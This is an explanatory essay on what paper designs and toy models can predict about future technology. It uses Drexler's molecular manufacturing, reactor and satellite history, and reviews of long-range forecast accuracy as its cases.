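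According to Rickover, an academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light, and its designer expects to build it quickly, mostly from off-the-shelf parts. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it is behind schedule because engineers have to do an immense amount of work on "apparently trivial items", especially corrosion.

His example was nuclear fuel. A typical academic design used uranium rods in a simple metal casing, surrounded by high-pressure water at 600 °F (about 315 °C). Each ton of fuel was supposed to yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat, but no such rod had yielded more than 4,000. Bare uranium reacts violently with water at 600 °F, and eight years of work had not produced a casing that performed really well even at 200 °F. Rickover thought academic designers dismissed problems like these as "mere technical details".

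The fuel eventually did far better than the academic designers had assumed. According to a note added when Nick Touran republished the memo in 2022, reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of fuel in hot, high-pressure water, partly because engineers replaced uranium metal with uranium oxide, which hot water hardly attacks. The paper design was a poor guide to what anyone could build in 1953, but it underestimated what would eventually be possible.

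### Drexler's rules for exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler tried to define what people can reliably learn from a machine that exists only on paper. His book *Radical Abundance* (2013) gives three rules for exploratory engineering: to study kinds of systems that current tools cannot build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer.

The second rule excludes a lot of speculation. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, says it rules out exploratory engineering on wormholes, because the physics is too new, and on a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because that would take a scientific discovery. The rule would have allowed a rocket in 1903, because it needed only known mechanics and chemistry.

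Thinking like an engineer mainly means leaving a wide *design margin*, the gap between what a design needs and what is known to be available. If a calculation might be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands, a scientist would want to find out why, but Drexler's engineer adds a 50% margin and moves on. Several errors can still combine to exceed the margin. If the result is the product of several estimates, each 10% too optimistic, a 50% margin covers four of them (1.1^4 is 1.46) but not five (1.1^5 is 1.61).

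Drexler also relies on many alternative designs, since only one has to work. If ten unrelated designs each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%. But if all ten depend on the same untested chemical reaction, they could all fail together.

Used this way, the method gives a lower limit on what future technology could do. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, gives the example of early rocket theorists. They lacked the metalworking skills to build a large launcher, but they knew rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures, so they could be confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit. Szabo stresses that the aim is to show what can happen, leaving others to work out how to build it.

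### How stiff must a molecular arm be?

Drexler's subject was *molecular manufacturing*, also called atomically precise manufacturing. In a 1981 paper, he argued that learning to design proteins would lead to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses a much more advanced version, in which factories use tiny conveyors and arms to bring molecules together so that they react in chosen places, then join the resulting parts into larger ones.

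One of the arms in the book is 100 nanometres (nm) long and 30 nm wide and has 49 parts besides its base, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. At that size, heat is a serious problem, because it keeps everything shaking. *Nanosystems* devotes a whole chapter to the resulting uncertainty in position. The simplest version of the calculation, which also appears in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, treats the arm as a spring:

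(typical position error)² = k × T / stiffness

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, k × T is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre (N/m), the typical error is the square root of 4.1 × 10^-22 m², or 0.02 nm. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nm apart, so the arm would usually be much closer to the right atom than to any other.

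A manufacturer cares how often the arm strays far enough to cause a mistake. If a step fails whenever the tip is at least 0.15 nm off target in either direction along one line, the normal distribution gives the failure rate.

| Stiffness | Typical error | Chance that a step fails | Average failures in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 50 | 20 million |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 1 in 5 million | about 190 |
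| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 6 trillion | 0.0002 |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | less than 1 in 10^24 | practically none |

Engineering details such as stiffness affect the failure rate far more than the typical error. Halving the stiffness raises the typical error by only 41%. But an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m could make a part in a billion steps with almost no risk of a flaw, while an arm half as stiff would leave about 190 flaws in every such part. Drexler calculated a failure rate of about 1 in 10^15 for his arm, which by this formula would require a stiffness of about 12 N/m.

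Freitas and Merkle warn in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that designers have to consider everything between the tool tip and the object it works on. Springs connected end to end are less stiff than any one of them alone. If the arm, the tool and the mounting each have a stiffness of 10 N/m, each would pass a separate test, but the combination has only 3.3 N/m, and the failure rate rises from 1 in 6 trillion to about 1 in 50,000.

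The calculation also assumes that a molecule in the right place will react in the right way. Most of the dispute over Drexler's proposal has been about that assumption.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Chemists raised objections early. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), Robert Silby of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, although they vibrate and bend. Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a degree in chemistry, added that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom but would need a lot of energy to let go of it. The stiffness calculation in *Nanosystems* addresses Silby's objection, at least for the arm. Garfinkel's objection later reappeared in a better-known form.

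Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains his exchange of letters with Smalley. Drexler wanted to position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to one another and need no fingers to hold them. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

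An illustration printed with the letters shows how a tool could release a reactive carbon group onto the object it is building. The tool pushes the group into a strained double bond on the object. It then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the carbon and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon attached to the object.

Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he wrote, they would need water, and could never make steel, silicon or anything else that living things cannot make. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and that machines controlling where molecules met would prevent most unwanted reactions. In *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he reported that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim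 that controlled chemistry requires water.

Drexler was right about fingers and water. Smalley had tried to prove molecular manufacturing impossible, but he had ruled out only a design that Drexler did not propose. Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires all the atoms involved to move in a particular way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

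*Nanosystems* analyses many candidate reactions, but only experiments can show how many of them work, and how often. Drexler's examples don't settle this. Chemists who grow diamond from a gas, for instance, do not choose where each atom goes.

### What the National Academies could not predict

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether factories could build large objects this way. It concluded that such factories would have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy. Drexler had given technical arguments that they could do all three, and the committee accepted that his arguments used established science. But it found that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that such systems would eventually reach, or even the range of reactions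 they could carry out.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, but the comparison only partly fits. Tsiolkovsky's main result required one number, the engine's exhaust speed, and chemists had already measured the heat of combustion that limits it. Drexler's results depend on thousands of reactions and moving parts that nobody had tested.

The committee also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It wanted proof-of-principle experiments and recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory.

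### What researchers have built since

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) reports that Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although he thought a well-organised effort might build one in that time. Nobody has built one, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the technology as still at an early stage and much of the literature as old and speculative.

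Researchers have made progress on individual steps. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) reports that Cowie and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has an extremely fine tip, to move pairs of carbon atoms and form carbon-carbon bonds. This is the closest anyone has come to the kind of reaction Drexler proposed. It is good evidence that such reactions are possible, but it does not show that they can be fast or reliable.

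Another experiment gives a better idea of speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves single molecules with a microscope tip. The system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on a copper surface, and the surface electrons behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, this took about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. Each move takes about a minute, and a person sometimes has to repair the tip.

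Drexler's 2015 estimate for a nanofactory was far higher. A conveyor that moves at 10 cm per second and carries molecules 1 nm apart delivers 100 million of them each second. Drexler divided this by 100 as a safety margin, leaving a million operations per second for each small device, which is 60 million times as fast as the Oak Ridge microscope. A billion moves would take the microscope about 1,900 years and Drexler's device about 17 minutes.

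The comparison is a little unfair, since the microscope is a research instrument and the system did not bond the molecules to one another. Lack of money may also explain some of the slow progress, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that the technology receives relatively little investment. But even Drexler's hundredfold margin is small compared with the gap between his estimate and anything researchers have measured.

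### Possible does not mean soon

In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), Robin Hanson thinks little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But he argues that showing what physical law allows does little to help predict how fast people will achieve it. Drexler's conclusions would be just as true if molecular manufacturing took a few centuries to develop at the current rate of progress, or millennia at a tenth of that rate.

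Hanson guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and inferred that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, those figures imply about 60 to 240 more years. One reader objected that his estimate assumes people will do all the work, and that advanced AI could speed it up. The objection looks stronger now that AI systems do research, though they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

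The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* reports that Drexler has also said the time needed is unknown. But *Radical Abundance* discusses a transformation "unfolding at Internet speeds", and Drexler worried that one country could suddenly gain a large military lead. Hanson found no argument for this except that a finished nanofactory would work quickly. He pointed out that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but that this did not let the first industrial country conquer the world.

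The case for suddenness depends heavily on how quickly a nanofactory could copy itself. Drexler estimated that one could make the parts for a copy in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the thirty doublings needed to turn one factory into a billion would take a little over eight hours. If each doubling took a month, they would take two and a half years, long enough for other countries to respond. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the first factory. Drexler expects a series of intermediate machines before it, starting with soft devices that work in water, so many people would probably know it was coming.

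### Which conclusions depend on the details

Conclusions about speed, yield, cost, reliability and dates usually depend on engineering details because they combine the performance of many parts, whereas limits that follow from conservation laws usually apply whatever the parts are. This is why Lawson's fusion threshold held up much better than the early estimate of the laser energy needed to reach it, and why estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption kept falling.

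Nanofactories have limits of the first kind too. Suppose that adding each carbon atom wastes one electronvolt of energy, a little over a quarter of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so building it releases 8 million joules of heat. A factory that makes its own mass in 1,000 seconds must therefore remove 8 kilowatts of heat per kilogram of its mass. A billion one-kilogram factories would produce 8 trillion watts of heat, more than twice the world's average electricity consumption. The waste per atom is a detail that better engineering could reduce, but every design needs a supply of energy and a way to remove heat, and Drexler made his 1,000-second estimate conditional on both.

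His cost estimate is much less secure. *Radical Abundance* puts the physical cost of products at about 20 cents per kilogram, after adjusting for stronger materials that weigh less, and treats the cost of the production equipment as almost negligible. A factory that produced its own mass every 1,000 seconds and lasted a year would make more than 30,000 times its mass, so it would add very little to the cost of each kilogram. If each round of production took a month, the factory would make only 12 times its mass. The estimate therefore depends on a speed that nobody has demonstrated, and it resembles the low costs that Rickover saw claimed for reactors that existed only on paper.

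A modeller can test any conclusion by making an untested assumption ten times less favourable and checking whether the answer changes. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 1 N/m instead of 10 still holds a molecule to within a fraction of the distance between atoms, so it can still aim at individual atoms. However, the same change defeats the claim that a factory can make flawless parts that each take a billion steps to build.

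### Warning signs in a sketch

A thin margin is the easiest warning sign to spot. If a design needs 90% of the available strength, speed or power, a single overlooked loss can make it fail. A wide margin is less reassuring when nobody has measured the quantity, as with Drexler's million operations per second, because the modeller doesn't know how much of the margin is real.

A long process whose steps must all succeed can fail often even when each step is reliable. A process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is 0.37. Small errors in the estimated reliability of each step also have a large effect on the estimate for the whole process.

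| Reliability of each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 99% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A modeller who can't distinguish 98% from 99.5% therefore can't say whether the process will usually fail or usually work. Checking the work along the way helps a great deal. Suppose the manufacturer divides the 100 steps into ten modules of ten steps each. About 90% of the modules will be good, and the manufacturer can throw away the rest. Joining ten good modules takes nine more steps, and there is a 91% chance that all nine succeed. The overall yield rises from 37% to 91%, though the manufacturer has to make about a tenth more modules. The National Research Council committee describes this kind of sorting as one way that both factories and living cells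 control errors. The sketch then has to include a method of finding bad modules, which may be the hardest part to build.

The third sign is that nobody has tested the parts together. A combination can go wrong even when every part meets its specification, as with the three springs in a row. The same happened with Rickover's fuel rods: uranium, metal casings and hot water were all familiar, but combining them caused trouble.

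But an unknown is not always a reason to reject a design. Drexler warns engineers not to let a related mystery distract them from a solution they already understand. A gap in knowledge matters if every version of the design depends on filling it. For example, molecular manufacturing in general needs a large enough set of reliable reactions, but engineers can usually replace a particular bearing or gear with another.

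### When to stop sketching and run an experiment

More calculation is worthwhile as long as it can change the conclusion, but it stops being useful once the answer depends on a number that must be measured. Frisch and Peierls reached that point in 1940, when they proposed separating a little uranium to check the critical size. For molecular manufacturing, the most important such number is how often a positioned molecule reacts as intended.

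A first experiment could repeat one carbon-placing reaction many times and count the failures. If none of n attempts fails, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. At a minute per attempt, the experiment takes longer the more reliable the reaction has to be.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed without a failure | Time at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
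| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| More than 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| More than 1 in 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 | 5.7 billion years |

The first two tests are practical and would help settle Smalley's last objection. Drexler's failure rate of 1 in 10^15 is too low to check by counting failures, so experimenters would have to measure the arm's stiffness and the spread of its positions, then extrapolate with the formula. They could trust the result only if they had ruled out other causes of failure.

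A second experiment should test several parts together, even if it works slowly. For example, a machine could add carbon to a structure 100 times in a row, check each addition and correct its own mistakes. Drexler's 2015 list of preparatory work consists mainly of computer models, a design language and a catalogue of parts. These would be useful once someone knows which reactions work. Until then, a short run of real reactions would narrow the range of possible speeds and yields more than further designs that assume them.

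## How often such forecasts have been right

Nobody has measured the accuracy of a representative sample of forecasts derived from toy models. The closest evidence comes from reviews of long-range technology forecasts in general, and many of those forecasts relied on trends or on an expert's judgement. The main reviews report success rates from a few percent to 76%. The rates differ largely because the reviewers chose different forecasts and counted different things as right.

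### Reviews of expert forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. This rule was strict, because a forecast failed even if seven judges gave it a 2 ("a good prediction") and only one gave it a 3 ("not yet").

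The judges gave high marks to forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and low marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

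Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more likely than that.

Two later reviews seem to contradict each other. Fye and colleagues (2013) studied forecasts that gave a date. In that study, according to Kott and Perconti (2018), 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts were. Kott and Perconti's own review, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found an average accuracy of 76% for 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

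The two reviews graded forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists whether a working system would exist anywhere in the world by 2020, so a technology that arrived ten years early still counted. They also gave partial credit and left out forecasts too vague to grade. Like Albright, they found information technology easier to forecast, with 87% accuracy against 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles.

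### Futurists and science fiction writers

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who describes the study in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, commissioned it and chose these three because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated how far each went beyond the conventional wisdom of its time.

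Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 44% of his predictions looking at least 30 years ahead right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Counting ambiguous cases as failures lowers these figures to 35%, 40% and 28%. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover.

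In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia and reached a much harsher verdict. He counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, although an admirer had put his accuracy at 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several other futurists were too vague to score.

Luu also thinks that Arb and Karnofsky were too generous. Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not count as predictions. The two also disagree about an earlier study, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale. About 12% of all the ratings were "true", but only three predictions had an average that rounded to "true". Luu's objection to the 12% is reasonable, because volunteers chose which predictions to rate. But averaging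 is harsh too, because if four people rate a prediction "true" and one rates it "false", the average rounds to "weakly true".

| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Dated forecasts, up to 10 years ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Dated forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |
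| 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Judged right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon | True as written | 7%, 3% and 10% |

The reviewers also disagree about whether expertise helps, and the answer probably depends on the question being forecast. Luu found that the most accurate predictors, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their field in depth, but admits picking them from memory. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that specific expertise made no difference. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting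 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concluded that we can learn little from past forecasts. Most were vague or gave no probabilities, and hardly any study compared them with a simple alternative, so nobody can tell whether getting 45% of them right is good or bad.

These reviews provide even less evidence about toy models. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert surveys were best at predicting whether it would. But quantitative methods include fitting curves to past data, which is very different from deriving a requirement from physics.

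### Clarke's relay satellites

One of Clarke's predictions did come from a toy model. In 1945 long-distance radio depended on the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects some radio waves. This method was unreliable and didn't work for television, so a television station served an area only about 100 miles across. *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) proposed relaying signals through stations in space.

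He wanted each station to stay above the same place on the ground, so it had to circle the Earth once a day. In a circular orbit of radius r, gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the station turning. If T is the time for one orbit, G the gravitational constant and M the Earth's mass, then:

G × M / r² = 4π² × r / T²

Rearranging gives the radius:

r³ = G × M × T² / (4π²)

For the Earth, G × M is 3.99 × 10^14 m³/s², and a day is 86,400 seconds. This makes r³ about 7.5 × 10^22 m³, so the station must be about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, or 36,000 km above the ground. It must also orbit above the equator in the direction of the Earth's rotation, or it would appear to move across the sky.

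The number of stations follows from geometry. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km and the orbit's is about 42,000 km, so a station's line of sight touches the surface 81 degrees around the Earth from the point directly below it (the cosine of 81 degrees is about 6,400/42,000). One station therefore covers 162 degrees of the equator, and two cover at most 324, which leaves a gap. Three stations spaced 120 degrees apart cover everywhere between about 72 degrees north and 72 degrees south, which is more than 95% of the Earth's surface.

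Engineers later built almost exactly this system. In 1964, Syncom 3 became the first satellite to stay above one place, and by 1969 Intelsat satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans covered nearly all of the inhabited world.

Clarke was wrong that the stations would need crews. According to History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites*, he imagined three crewed stations. He expected rockets to bring supplies and replacement crews. This made sense with the electronics of 1945, which relied on glass valves that burned out. If a station had 1,000 valves and each lasted 5,000 hours on average, one would fail about every five hours, so somebody would have to be there to replace it.

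The transistor, invented in 1947, lasted far longer than vacuum tubes and used much less power. Practical solar cells followed in 1954. Intelsat's first satellite, launched in 1965, weighed about 40 kg in orbit and worked for almost four years without a repair. No crew has ever lived in geostationary orbit, so if relay stations had needed people on board, they might still not exist.

Any system of this kind needed that radius and at least that number of stations, however good its electronics were. The crew was just part of Clarke's particular design. Anyone who had estimated the system's cost from that design would have included living quarters and a regular rocket service that nobody needed.

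Clarke also got the date wrong. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, he placed such relays perhaps half a century ahead, but Syncom 3 arrived after 19 years. Kott and Perconti would have counted this celebrated prediction as a success. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure, because they allowed an error of 30%, which is 15 years on a 50-year forecast, and their window would have opened only in 1980.

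### Why famous successes are weak evidence

People remember Clarke's satellites because they worked, but few remember that he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater by 2010. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1981 that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. If engineers publish 200 sketches of future machines, a 5% success rate produces ten successes and a 50% rate produces a hundred, but a history book with room for five successes would look the same either way. Luu makes a similar point about individuals, noting that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

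People also remember vague predictions as more accurate than they were. Clarke's later article in American Heritage traced the idea of relay satellites to his 1945 paper and said it was first realised in December 1958, when an American satellite broadcast a message from President Eisenhower. That satellite was in a low orbit and could not stay above one place. The date the proposal came true could be 1958, 1964 or 1969, depending on how much of it has to be fulfilled.

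People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to interpret them generously. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports a score of 67% for forecasts made with colleagues. The futurist was disappointed that Albright's independent judges had judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts correct.

Hindsight can also make graders too harsh. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, often smirked at claims from the 1950s before realising that they had come true under other names. Independent graders also don't always agree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade some of Asimov's predictions, and it gave the same score as Arb in only seven cases out of ten.

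Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. *Technology Forecasting as an Influence on Technological Innovation* points out that every decision to support or ignore a technology rests on assumptions about its future. Luu recalls that chip companies used to race to beat the industry's published roadmap, so a forecast of smaller transistors became a target. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum on the atomic bomb led to the committee that recommended building one. Clarke's influence is less clear, because the engineer John Pierce worked out similar relays at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s without knowing about Clarke's paper.

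A persuasive forecast can attract money and make a capability arrive sooner, but it can't change the radius of a 24-hour orbit. Self-fulfilment is therefore a bigger problem when judging predicted dates than when judging predicted physical requirements. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If governments stop anyone from making mirror bacteria, nobody will find out whether the predictions about them were right.

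### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a complete set of models written down before anyone knew the outcome, such as every design study a journal published in one year, so that forgotten models are counted too. Each forecast would also have to be precise enough to grade. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the study by Fye and colleagues scored a forecast only if it named a technology, said what would happen and when, and was specific enough to check afterwards. The modellers should also give probabilities, because being right half the time matches a claim of 50% confidence but falls far short of a claim of 95%.

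Graders should score requirements, consequences and dates separately, because a combined score would hide differences in accuracy between them. Lawson's threshold for fusion has held up since 1955, for example, while the predicted dates for working reactors kept slipping. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar conclusion about a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her view that most of the expected machines now exist, but most have had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated".

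Researchers can test some forecasts about what a capability requires before it exists, as fusion researchers do whenever an experiment falls short of ignition. They usually can't test forecasts about its consequences until someone builds it. If nobody builds a nanofactory, predictions about its effects on the economy are untested rather than wrong. But leaving them out means the success rate covers only capabilities that arrived, and these may have been the easiest to understand.

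The test also needs a simple forecast for comparison. Suppose that 3 out of 10 proposed capabilities arrive within 20 years. Someone who predicted that none would arrive would be right 70% of the time, so a detailed model with the same accuracy would be no improvement. Simple forecasts can be hard to beat. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on forecasting the progress of AI training runs. Across all the data sources, none did better than assuming that the score would stay the same.

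A model's forecast can also be compared with one made by extending a trend, although extending a trend can go badly wrong. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. A model is useful when its forecast departs from the trend and turns out to be right. Clarke's model was useful in this way, because extending the 1945 trend in the range of television stations would not have led anyone to predict three relays 36,000 km above the equator.

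Finally, the sample has to be large. Asimov got five right and one wrong in Arb's strictest category, difficult technology predictions with a definite date, excluding four ambiguous cases. That is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Even 10 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between 27% and 73%.
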